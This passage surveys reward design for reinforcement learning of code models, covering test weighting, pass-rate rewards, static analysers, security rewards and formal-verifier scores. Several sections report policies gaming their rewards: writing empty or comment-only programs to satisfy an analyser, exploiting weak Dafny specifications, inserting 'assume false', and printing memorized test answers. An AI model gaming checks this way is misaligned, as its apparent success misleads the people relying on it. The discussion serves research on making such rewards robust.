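For example, ten programs might be scored on ten tests. Each of the nine easy tests is passed by nine programs, and the hard test by only one. The plain pass rate gives every test a weight of 0.1, so the mean reward is 0.1 × (9 × 0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82, of which the easy tests contribute 0.81. Program A passes the nine easy tests and earns 0.9. Program B passes the hard test and seven easy ones and earns 0.8. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.08 for A and −0.02 for B, so the update discourages the only program that passed the hard test.

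Real test suites are often this lopsided. In CodeContests, a collection of programming contest problems, Wang and colleagues counted a test as easy if more than 80% of programs passed it before training. In 58% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy. The imbalance also grows during training, as the policy learns to pass tests of medium difficulty.

### Weighting tests by difficulty and number

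VeRPO gives each test a weight that depends on how many programs pass it and on how many other tests have a similar pass rate:

wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ) ÷ Dⱼ

Dⱼ = sum of exp(−(ρⱼ − ρₖ)² ÷ 2σ²) over all tests k

The numerator is larger for harder tests, and α controls by how much. Dⱼ is roughly the number of tests whose pass rate is close to that of test j, including test j itself. Dividing by Dⱼ makes a group of tests with similar pass rates share the weight that one of them would have had alone. The width σ determines what counts as close, and the method sets it to half the standard deviation of the pass rates. The method also adds a tiny constant to Dⱼ to prevent division by zero.

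For the ten tests above, σ is 0.12. Because the pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 are so far apart, Dⱼ is 9 for each easy test and 1 for the hard one. With α = 1, each easy test has a weight of exp(−0.9) ÷ 9, or about 0.045, and the hard test has a weight of exp(−0.1), or about 0.905.

| | Plain pass rate | VeRPO's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Group's mean reward | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Reward of A (nine easy tests) | 0.90 | 0.41 |
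| Reward of B (hard test and seven easy ones) | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Advantage of A | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| Advantage of B | −0.02 | +0.76 |

The experiments use α = 2, which gives −0.07 and +0.72 here.

With only ten tests, the difficulty factor would have put B ahead even without the division by Dⱼ, but longer test suites need it. One of the paper's examples has 100 easy tests with a pass rate of 0.95 and one hard test with a pass rate of 0.2. A program that passes the hard test and 90 of the easy ones gets an advantage of −0.21 from difficulty weights alone and +0.53 after the division.

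These weights have a side effect. A program that passes all ten tests in the table's example would earn 1.31, only 0.09 more than B, because the two easy tests that B fails are worth so little. VeRPO therefore adds the usual reward for passing the full suite:

advantage = (full-suite reward − its group mean) + β × (weighted test reward − its group mean)

The experiments set β to 1 and let the policy revise a failed program after seeing the test results, with up to four attempts per rollout. Each attempt gets its own weighted test reward. The full-suite reward applies to the whole rollout and shrinks by 5% with every attempt, so that succeeding earlier gives a larger reward.

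The method gets no signal from a test that every program fails, whatever the test's weight, because the test adds nothing to any reward. The method can also reward faulty programs when a test's expected output is wrong. Correct programs fail such a test, so its pass rate is low and its weight is high, and a faulty program that happens to produce that output gets a large bonus.

Whether B should score higher than A depends on why it fails two easy tests. It may have the right algorithm with a small bug, or it may pass the hard test by luck. *MiMo* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, offers two other scoring rules, based on the subtasks of the International Olympiad in Informatics. Both group tests by difficulty, measured by how often several models pass them. Under the strict rule, a program earns a group's points only if it passes every test in that group and in all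 easier groups. A would earn the points for the easy tests, and B would earn nothing. The soft rule divides each group's points equally among its tests. If the easy group and the hard test are worth half a point each, A earns 0.5 and B about 0.89. The soft rule also keeps a large number of easy tests from dominating the score, but it uses fixed groups instead of a formula.

### What the weights added

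Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with about 8 billion parameters, on 7,436 problems from the TACO collection, with an average of 104 tests per problem. With the outcome reward, every solution got the same reward in 60% to 70% of groups, so those groups gave GRPO no signal. With VeRPO, the share was below 25% for most of training. Computing the weights took 0.1 seconds per training step, less than 0.02% of the total time.

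The next table gives pass@1 with up to four attempts per problem, on problems from the contest site Codeforces and on LiveCodeBench. "Difficulty weights" are VeRPO's weights without the division by Dⱼ.

| Reward during training | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, standard GRPO | 31.61% | 30.50% |
| Outcome reward, with VeRPO's other changes | 34.68% | 30.64% |
| Pass rate only | 29.41% | 29.64% |
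| Difficulty weights only | 35.23% | 30.28% |
| VeRPO's weights only | 37.62% | 31.14% |
| Outcome reward and pass rate | 35.75% | 32.00% |
| Outcome reward and difficulty weights | 35.11% | 30.57% |
| Outcome reward and VeRPO's weights | 40.44% | 33.07% |

VeRPO beat standard GRPO by 8.83 percentage points on Codeforces, but only part of that gain came from partial credit. VeRPO also doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and it reduces the reward for late success. With these two changes but no partial credit, the model scored 34.68%. Adding partial credit from weighted tests raised the score by another 5.76 points.

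The pass rate alone did worse than standard GRPO on both benchmarks. Combined with the outcome reward, it added 1.07 points on Codeforces. Difficulty weights added less than half a point there and slightly lowered the score on LiveCodeBench. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from correcting for the number of similar tests, as the derivation predicts. However, the table has only one score per configuration, so differences of a point may be chance.

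The gain on Codeforces is also the largest in the paper. Across all benchmarks, VeRPO beat GRPO by 3.12 points on average when the policy had several attempts and by 1.26 when it had only one. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 3.53 points on average. Its largest gain was 6.29 points on LiveCodeBench, compared with 2.86 on Codeforces. The improvement carried over to another model, but its size on any one benchmark is hard to predict.

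### Pass rate against pass or fail

Some developers avoid partial credit. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* explains that DeepCoder's outcome-focused reward is meant to prevent tricks such as printing memorized answers to public tests. Training can work well without partial credit. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* reports that training a model on the same problems with an outcome reward raised its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench from 60.79% to 67.87%.

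The most careful comparison is in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They trained three models with each reward for 768 updates, using 16 rollouts per problem and identical settings. For one model, they repeated the comparison with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the results on 403 test problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 programs passes.

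| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, outcome reward | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, outcome reward | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The pass-rate reward made no clear difference to pass@1 in three of the four comparisons and lowered it by 2.2 points in the other. It lowered pass@16 slightly in all four, by about seven to nine problems each time.

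With GRPO, rewarding the pass rate sped up early training, but the outcome reward later caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies small differences in partial credit while full passes are still rare.

The first model also learned to solve nearly the same problems with either reward. On 97% of the 3,521 training problems, either both versions of the model solved the problem at least once or neither did. The pass-rate version alone solved 45 problems, and the outcome version alone solved 52. If partial credit helped the model solve problems it otherwise could not, the first number should be much larger than the second.

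Two variants did no better. Giving harder tests more weight, in a scheme modelled on *MiMo*, gave 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16. Using the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the outcome reward for the rest gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the outcome reward throughout. The weak result for difficulty weights is consistent with VeRPO's ablation. Li and colleagues did not test a correction for the number of similar tests, so their results do not contradict VeRPO's gains.

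### Why denser rewards did not help

Li and colleagues found that, among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% had at least three distinct pass rates. This ruled out one possible explanation, that programs tend to pass or fail all of a problem's tests together, which would make the pass rate little more than a pass/fail score.

They then checked whether the extra signal pushes the policy in a useful direction. They took 392 problems from early in training on which all 16 rollouts failed, and used a stronger model to find a correct solution to each. One small update from the failed rollouts barely changed the probability of the correct solution. When they added a rewritten correct solution to the group, the same kind of update raised the probability noticeably.

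Updates from single programs showed why. Within one group, updates from some failed programs made the correct solution more probable, while others made it less probable, and the effects largely cancelled out. The test measured the probability of only one correct solution, so it could miss updates that made other correct solutions more probable.

To find the source of the conflict, Li and colleagues had a language model compare every failed program with the correct solution. The model separated near misses, which need a small fix, from programs with an unsuitable method, such as the wrong algorithm or one that is too slow. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 36.5% of those 318, the best program with an unsuitable method passed more tests than the best near miss. In 57.4% of all groups, at least one program with an unsuitable method had a positive advantage while a near miss had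 a negative one. The group in the first table has this conflict, because the program that always returns 0 gets +0.125 and the one with `n = 1` gets −0.375.

In one of their examples, the task is to compute, for each number in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12,345. One failed program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each number in turn. It passed 84% of the tests but ran out of time on large grids, where the product becomes enormous. Another program used a better method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests, so the update favoured the first program even though it could never handle large grids.

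The 36.5% figure is fairly robust. Repeating the analysis with other instructions and another judge model gave 29% to 37%. The 57.4% figure is less robust, since the repeats gave 22% to 42%. Part of that drop came from hiding each program's pass rate, which the judge could see in the original analysis. Even at the lowest estimate, the reward pushes in a harmful direction in more than a fifth of these groups.

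### When the policy never succeeds

The case for partial credit is strongest when the outcome reward gives no signal. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, created this situation with Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots. They turned the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen before. Qwen3-4B failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts.

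As expected, the model made no progress when trained with the outcome reward alone. With the pass rate alone, it made some progress for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test. Starting with the pass rate and then switching to the outcome reward worked. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

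Li and colleagues tried the same sequence and gained nothing, probably because their models could already solve many of the training problems, so the outcome reward already had successes to reinforce. In the puzzle experiment, the pass rate was useful because it produced a few full passes, which the outcome reward then reinforced. In both studies, the pass rate alone failed to produce better final programs.

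Results from programming with unfamiliar software libraries fit this explanation. In *Option-GRPO* (2026), a model trained with only a pass/fail reward scored 34.2%, while one trained with a reward that combined several layers of execution checks with measures of quality and consistency scored 61.4%. The quality and consistency measures make it hard to isolate the effect of the layers, but plain GRPO with the layered execution reward alone reached 52.7%, which suggests that the layers contributed much of the gain.

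If a policy fails every test, even the pass rate is 0 for the whole group. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) therefore give credit for reaching earlier stages. Valid syntax earns 0.2, running without an error 0.4 and printing any output 0.6. The share of tests passed determines the remaining 0.4. Their trial used only 20 problems, and the best model passed at least one test on one of them. They did not train a model with an outcome reward for comparison, so the trial does not show whether the stages helped. The scheme also gives the policy little incentive to solve the problem, because a program that prints anything earns at least 0.6 out of 1.

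### Small partial credit for unreliable tests

Partial credit can also reduce the effect of faulty tests. A correct program that fails one invalid test gets an outcome reward of 0, the same as a program that does nothing useful. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) generated tests with a language model and filtered out those that broke the problem's rules, but about 10% of the remaining tests were still invalid.

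Their reward is 1.1 if a program passes every test, −0.1 if it fails every test, and a tenth of its pass rate otherwise. A program that passes 39 of 40 tests gets about 0.098, far less than the 1.1 for a full pass but more than the 0.05 for passing half. They trained Qwen3-32B on three sets of tests and measured its score on LiveCodeBench.

| Tests used in training | Outcome reward | Small partial credit |
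|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | 65.41% | 66.30% |
| New tests, filtered | 67.84% | 68.39% |
| New tests, without the filter | 66.02% | 67.21% |

Partial credit produced small gains with every set of tests. It helped most with the least reliable tests, as expected given its purpose. Improving the tests raised the score by 2.43 points, more than partial credit did in any row.

Keeping the partial credit small makes a full pass stand out when the group contains one. In a group where every program passes some tests but not all, the factor of one tenth cancels out if training divides by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does. This may be why Zhang and colleagues saw little change when they varied the factor between 0.05 and 0.20. For the same reason, the cap does not prevent the conflicts that Li and colleagues found, which arise in groups without a full pass.

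### Redundant and dependent tests

A pass rate counts each test separately, but many tests check the same thing. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) measured this by randomly deleting official tests for 500 problems from the contest site AtCoder. Deleting 60% of the tests lowered precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct) by only 0.63%.

Redundant tests can badly distort a pass rate, though they do little harm to an outcome reward beyond taking time to run. Suppose we add two tests to the counting problem, `[-1]` and `[-5, -2, -8]`. Each of the four programs in the first table gets the same result on these as on `[-4, -7]`, so the new tests add no information. Yet the program that always returns 0 now passes four of six tests, and its advantage doubles from +0.125 to +0.25.

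Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, measure redundancy with a table that has a row for each wrong program and a column for each test. The table's rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. It gives the number of independent error patterns and an upper limit on how many tests are needed to catch all the wrong programs. For the four programs above, the rank is 4 with the original tests and stays at 4 after adding the two new ones.

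VeRPO would divide the weight among the three similar tests because their pass rates are equal. But it uses only the number of programs that pass each test, not which ones. If half of the programs pass one test and the other half pass another, the two tests detect different mistakes, yet VeRPO treats them as near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues instead group tests by which faulty programs fail them and keep representatives of each group. With an outcome reward and about 40 tests per problem, this selection raised the LiveCodeBench score from 66.82% to 67.84%.

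Tests can also depend on one another. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) points out that a test normally stops at its first failed assertion, so separate credit for each assertion requires splitting them into tests that can run independently. Otherwise, the order of the assertions can change the reward for the same program. If one test function checked all four lists for `count_pos` and the program failed only on `[0, 5]`, the test would record no successes with `[0, 5]` first and three with it last.

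Collecting a result for every test also takes more computing time. *HARDTESTGEN* stops running a program as soon as it fails one test, because its outcome reward is then 0. Computing a pass-rate reward requires running the remaining tests, including any on which a slow program uses up its whole time limit.

For bug fixes in existing projects, many of the tests have nothing to do with the bug. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) distinguishes tests that fail before the fix and should pass after it from tests that should pass both before and after. It runs each test eight times and removes any with unstable results, because these could give different rewards to identical programs. Even with stable tests, the pass rate is not a good reward here. If 2 tests depend on the fix and 98 already pass, a patch that changes nothing earns 0.98, while a patch that fixes the bug but breaks three other tests earns 0.97.

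## Scores from static analysers and formal verifiers

Tests check a program only on the inputs they contain. Static analysers and formal verifiers examine the code without running it. A static analyser searches for known kinds of fault, while a formal verifier tries to prove that the program meets a written specification on every possible input. Both usually give a line number with each finding, so they seem well suited to line-level rewards, but most training methods reduce the findings to one score for the whole program.

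### What a tool can find without running the program

A parser checks that the code follows the language's grammar. A type checker works out what kind of value each variable can hold and reports operations that don't fit, such as adding a number to a string. A linter looks for suspicious patterns, such as undefined names, unused variables and code that can never run, and usually checks style too. A security analyser looks for patterns that attackers can exploit.

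None of these tools would find the mistake in `count_pos`, because `x >= 0` is valid code and matches no known error pattern. Pylint, a Python linter, would report that the function has no docstring, but it would report the same for the correct version with `>`. A reward based on Pylint's score therefore can't distinguish the two versions, and it would rank a well-documented wrong function above an undocumented correct one.

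Turning a finding into a token-level reward is simple. The tool reports where the problem starts and ends, and the training software penalizes the tokens that overlap this span. Suppose line 2 of `count_pos` is mistakenly `total = 0`, which leaves `n` undefined. A linter that reports the undefined `n` would put the penalty on line 5 instead of line 2, just as Python's crash report does, but it would find the problem without a test having to reach line 5.

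Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, combine several such checks. At each token, PPO receives a weighted sum of the following parts:

reward at a token = syntax score + linter score + drift penalty + task-specific scores

A grammar checker flags invalid tokens while the policy is still generating code. Once the program is complete, the training software assigns the findings of Ruff, another Python linter, to the tokens responsible for them. On robot-control tasks, it does the same with errors from a robot simulator. Test results have no location, so the software spreads them evenly over all the code tokens. All of these scores come from fixed checks, and the only learned part is PPO's value model. This is one of the few systems in which a fixed check scores particular tokens of ordinary code.

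The policy was a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training raised its pass@1 on MBPP from 46.0% to 65.3%. On 80 robot-control tasks, the original model produced 77 programs with Python errors and solved none. After training, 11 programs had Python errors and 14 solved their task. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 30 without this training.

These gains are large, but Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues did not train a model with the same checks and a single reward at the last token. The gains may therefore come mainly from the checks rather than from where the rewards are placed. The paper lists this comparison as future work, along with a remedy for length bias. A test score repeated at every token creates this bias in the same way as summed line scores.

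### Rewards for secure code

Security is a natural use for static analysis because ordinary tests rarely try to attack a program. Consider a function that looks up hotel rooms:

```
1  def find_rooms(cur, room_type):
2      q = "SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE type = '" + room_type + "'"
3      return cur.execute(q).fetchall()
```

The code returns the right rooms for any normal request, but an attacker can enter text that closes the quoted string and adds a database command (SQL injection). The usual fix is to put a question mark in the query and pass `room_type` separately, so that the database treats it only as data.

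In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an analyser that detects 18 types of weakness, including this one. It traces how data moves through the program and reports any path that carries user input to a sensitive operation, such as a database call, without a safeguard. For `find_rooms`, the path runs from line 1 through line 2 to line 3. The fault therefore lies in how the lines connect, although a programmer would probably fix it in lines 2 and 3.

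Their training method, ReaL, gives a program a quality score of 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise, without using the path. The reward is a weighted average of this score and the share of tests passed, but a program that can't run gets −1. Both scores come from checks rather than a learned model, but they apply to the whole program.

Yao and colleagues also trained models on each score separately. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 85 database problems.

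| Reward during training | Passes all tests | Analyser finds nothing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyser only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and analyser | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Training on tests alone nearly eliminated secure programs. The tests rewarded vulnerable and safe queries equally, so nothing in the reward kept the policy from drifting towards vulnerable ones. Two smaller models drifted the same way on these problems. On a broader set of security problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's share of secure programs fell only from 39.0% to 34.8%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

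When early experiments on another dataset rewarded only the analyser's verdict, the policy learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, in which an analyser finds no faults. The combined reward discourages this by including a test score.

The same analyser supplied the reward and graded the final programs, so a score of 100% shows that the programs passed its checks, not that they are secure. Yao and colleagues designed the analyser to catch as many vulnerabilities as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, but it still relies on rules of thumb to recognize safeguards. Training with the analyser led to better results than training with tests written to expose vulnerabilities. Grading with the same analyser favours it in that comparison, but can't explain why more programs also passed the ordinary tests (75.6% against 63.4% on the broader problems).

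### Token rewards from a teacher model

SRCode, the method in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026), rewards individual tokens, but a language model chooses them. This model, a teacher with 480 billion parameters, reads each program and picks out the tokens that implement security measures, such as a check that an index is within bounds. Each of these tokens earns 0.2. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, the training software divides a penalty evenly among all the program's tokens. It then adds the score of a separate reward model.

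The even penalty reflects the difficulty of assigning blame to particular tokens. Many vulnerabilities come from missing code, such as a check that the program never makes, so no token in the program is responsible for them. The same problem arose with web pages that lacked the code to handle a key press.

The rewards can outweigh the penalty. According to the formula, the total penalty doesn't grow with the program's length, while the total reward grows with every token the teacher selects. The paper sets both the reward per token and the upper limit on the penalty to 0.2. If this limit applies to the whole program, a vulnerable program with five selected tokens gains 1.0 and loses at most 0.2. A policy could then earn more by adding redundant checks than by removing the vulnerability.

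No part of this reward is verifiable. CodeQL, an established security analyser, helps check the repaired programs in the training data and grades one of the benchmarks, but it does not score the policy's programs during reinforcement learning.

Quan and colleagues measured how often a 7-billion-parameter model's C and C++ programs were both correct and secure.

| Training | Correct and secure |
|---|---|
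| None | 28.9% |
| Imitating examples of finding and fixing vulnerabilities | 32.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning without token rewards | 30.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with token rewards | 38.5% |

Token rewards added 7.7 percentage points, or about four tasks if the test set has 52, as the scores suggest. But removing them also removed the teacher's entire contribution, leaving only the reward model's score. The gain could therefore come from the teacher judging code better than the reward model as much as from rewarding specific tokens. A fairer test would apply the teacher's verdict to the whole program in one run and to the selected tokens in another.

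### A learned scorer for unfinished code

Most analysers need a complete program. *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a PRM to predict security from incomplete code. Each step is a block of code separated from the next by a blank line, so it often contains several lines.

The labels come from analysers, human experts and security patches. The labelling software compares a vulnerable function with its repaired version, then marks every block that the patch changed as vulnerable and all blocks of the repaired version as safe. This takes much less compute than completing each prefix many times, but a patch can also change lines unrelated to the vulnerability. A patch that only inserts a missing check changes no existing line, so the comparison alone would leave the vulnerable version without a negative label.

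The PRM's score for a block is its predicted probability that the block is safe minus its predicted probability that it is vulnerable. To score a whole program, the method takes a weighted average in which low scores count most:

weight of block i = exp(−rᵢ / τ) ÷ sum of exp(−rⱼ / τ) over all blocks j

Here rᵢ is the block's score and τ controls how strongly the worst blocks dominate. With τ = 0.5, blocks that score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6 have weights of about 0.04, 0.05 and 0.90, and the program scores about −0.46. A plain average would give +0.37 and hide the dangerous block. The weighting serves a similar purpose to the minimum that Cheng and colleagues used for mathematical steps.

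In two public datasets, the vulnerable examples were up to three times as long as the safe ones, so the PRM could have learned to judge code by its length rather than its security. Yu and colleagues excluded this data from training.

They used the PRM to detect vulnerabilities and to choose among candidate programs. On a benchmark that requires programs to be both correct and secure, choosing with the PRM raised the share that were both by about 13 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, which tests only correctness, the PRM helped a 7-billion-parameter model less than a general-purpose PRM did (41.5% pass@1 against 43.4%). They suggest that its scores could also serve as training rewards, but these experiments don't test that. A policy trained on the scores could learn to exploit them, as policies did with other PRMs.

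### Five rewards on four models

The security studies change the data, the judge and the placement of the reward together. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, hold more of the training fixed and change the reward. They compared five rewards, each applied to the whole program:

- **Format:** 1 if the answer contains any code.
- **Syntax:** 1 if the code parses.
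- **Similarity:** how closely the text and syntax tree match a reference solution.
- **Static checking:** Pylint's score out of 10, divided by 10, for code that parses.
- **Execution:** the pass rate.

They used GRPO to train four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard problems. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder generate code from left to right. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start with a row of blank tokens and fill them in over many passes. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval.

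| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.4% | 84.8% | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| Format | 88.4% | 84.1% | 62.2% | 64.0% |
| Syntax | 89.6% | 84.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Similarity | 86.6% | 84.1% | 68.9% | 64.0% |
| Static checking | 85.4% | 85.4% | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| Execution | 91.5% | 84.8% | 59.1% | 68.3% |

For Qwen2.5-Coder, execution raised the score by 3.1 percentage points and static checking lowered it by 3.0. Each change is only five of the 164 problems. Even if execution fixed five problems and broke none, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If it fixed ten and broke five, that would rise to about 30%. These percentages account only for the choice of test problems, not for possible variation between training runs, because each configuration was trained only once.

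Other results in the study confirm that differences of this size mean little. When Ouyang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder on easier problems, the format reward, which checks only that an answer contains code, also brought it to 91.5%, matching the best result from running tests on hard problems. Among the runs on hard problems, static checking gave the model its highest score on MBPP, 86.2% compared with 82.5% before training, but it lowered the score from 70.9% to 69.8% on a version of MBPP with more thorough tests.

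DiffuCoder's fall from 65.2% to 49.4% with the syntax reward is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall is a net loss of 26 problems. Even if 46 problems got worse and 20 improved, chance would produce such an uneven split only about 0.2% of the time. The syntax reward also lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score when the model trained on easy or medium problems, so the harm does not depend on one unlucky run.

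The cause is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that diffusion models are more sensitive to rewards because they can't respond by writing longer answers. But the syntax reward raised the MBPP score of Dream-Coder, also a diffusion model, from 76.5% to 79.4%. The diffusion models were also trained with different settings, including a limit of 256 tokens per answer instead of 2,048 and a looser limit on how far each update could move the policy. The study can't separate the effects of these settings from the effects of how the models generate text.

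The more dependable advantage of static checking is that it adds little training time. Execution roughly doubled the training time of the two left-to-right models compared with the format and syntax rewards. The scores suggest that static checking may do little harm to correctness on these benchmarks, and because Pylint does not detect mistakes like a wrong `>=`, its checks give no reason to expect more. This conclusion is weaker than the paper's, which recommends static checking as a strong alternative to execution.

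### How a verifier divides a proof

A formal verifier can detect the mistake in `count_pos` if someone has specified what the function should do. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a similar tool for Rust. Here is the function in Dafny, still with the mistake. The helper `Pos(xs, k)`, defined elsewhere, counts the positive values among the first `k` elements of `xs`.

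```
1   method count_pos(xs: seq<int>) returns (n: int)
2     ensures n == Pos(xs, |xs|)
3   {
4     n := 0;
5     var i := 0;
6     while i < |xs|
7       invariant 0 <= i <= |xs|
8       invariant n == Pos(xs, i)
9     {
10      if xs[i] >= 0 { n := n + 1; }
11      i := i + 1;
12    }
13  }
```

Line 2 is the *specification*, which states what must be true when the method ends. Lines 7 and 8 are *loop invariants*, statements that must hold before the loop starts and after each pass. The verifier uses them to prove that the code meets the specification, because it can't check every possible number of passes.

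Dafny turns the program into separate logical statements, called *proof obligations*, and passes them to an automatic solver. Here the solver must prove that `xs[i]` never reads beyond the end of the list, that both invariants hold at the start and after each pass, that the loop ends, and that line 2 holds at the end. It can prove them all when line 10 uses `>`, but with `>=` it can't prove that line 8 still holds after a pass, because the next element might be zero.

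This result covers every list, including those that no test contains, but it locates the mistake less precisely. Dafny flags the invariant in line 8, while the mistake is in line 10. Dafny also assumes the invariant when it checks the code after the loop, so it still accepts line 2. A penalty on the flagged line would therefore fall on a correct statement about what the loop should do.

A verifier can also reject correct code. If line 10 has the right comparison but line 8 is missing, Dafny can't prove line 2. The policy has to write both a correct program and enough of its proof, so a reward of 1 for complete verification and 0 otherwise is often sparser than a reward based on tests.

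### Specifications that are easy to satisfy

A proof is only as useful as its specification. If line 2 said only `ensures n >= 0`, a method containing just `n := 0` would verify. The faulty loop would also verify if the policy weakened line 8 to `invariant n >= 0`.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems that others had translated into Dafny. The reward was 1 for a program that verified, 0.1 for one that compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. On held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

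Part of this apparent progress came from faulty specifications. One problem asked for a calculation about packing cowbells, but its specification required only a non-negative result. The policy answered `result := 0` and received full reward. In another problem, the specification used a helper function that computed the answer, and the policy called that function. The same shortcut works in the example above, where `n := Pos(xs, |xs|)` satisfies line 2 without a loop. Tan examined the logged answers to five problems, so the thesis doesn't establish how much of the reward came from such shortcuts.

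He then had a language model rate each specification for how well it matched the task and how much of the solution it gave away. This filter reduced a larger collection from 2,334 problems to 1,149. A fixed check still computes the reward, but the choice of specifications now depends on the language model's ratings. On the filtered problems, the average reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097 by the end of training.

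A second experiment let the policy revise a failed program up to three times using the verifier's error messages. By the end of training, it solved 31.1% of the held-out problems within four attempts, up from 5.4% at the start. That increase is a better measure of what training achieved than the thesis's comparison with the 9.7% from the earlier run, because the second experiment used a different model, with 30 billion parameters, and the 9.7% is an average reward that includes credit for compiling.

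The policy made little use of the error messages, and did not learn to repair faults from precise information about them alone. In the held-out logs, 87 of the 90 successful answers verified on the first attempt. When the first attempt failed during training, later attempts often shrank to almost nothing.

### Scoring partial proofs

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give credit for the obligations that a program satisfies. They sort obligations into postconditions (such as line 2), preconditions for calling other methods, safety checks, loop invariants and termination. For each category c, let N be the number of obligations that the problem requires and e the number of failures that the verifier reports:

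category score = max(0, N − e) ÷ N

The *obligation ratio* is a weighted average of these scores. When the policy writes both the code and the proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. The software sets the counts before the policy starts, so that the policy can't raise its score by adding trivially true invariants.

Suppose `count_pos` has one postcondition, one safety check, two invariants and one termination check. The version with `>=` fails one invariant, so its ratio is (1 + 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.25) ÷ 2, or about 0.94. A version with the correct comparison but without line 8 fails the postcondition, so its ratio is (0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.5. The program with the wrong code therefore scores higher than the one with an incomplete proof. Pass rates can be similarly misleading about how close a program is to correct.

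The final score includes a large bonus for a complete proof and penalties for cheating. Without the penalties, a policy could earn the bonus by weakening the specification or inserting a statement like `assume false`, from which the verifier can prove anything. The training software compares the submitted specification with the original and searches the proof for such assumptions.

| Submission | Score |
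|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Proof that changes the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

These safeguards protect whatever specification the policy receives, good or bad. If the original specification were `ensures n >= 0`, `n := 0` would still earn the full bonus.

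The score applies to a whole attempt, which can include up to 20 rounds of editing and checking. GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same advantage. The verifier's line numbers reach the policy only as text it can read before its next edit. A second model, trained beforehand to write proofs, also rewrites each submission's proof, and the policy receives the higher of the two scores.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. The first task is to write the code and its proof, and the second is to write only the proof for code that is already correct. The table shows the share of held-out programs that a 35-billion-parameter model verified.

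| Training | Code and proof | Proof only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| 1 for a complete proof, otherwise 0 | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Credit for each obligation, with bonus and penalties | 93.5% | 76.7% |

On the first task, the model trained with a dense reward scored 22.5 percentage points higher than the one trained with a pass/fail reward, which is among the largest such gaps in work on code. The two runs used the same environment, number of steps and settings. The paper reports each model's best version on the held-out programs, which makes all the trained scores somewhat too high but can hardly explain so large a gap.

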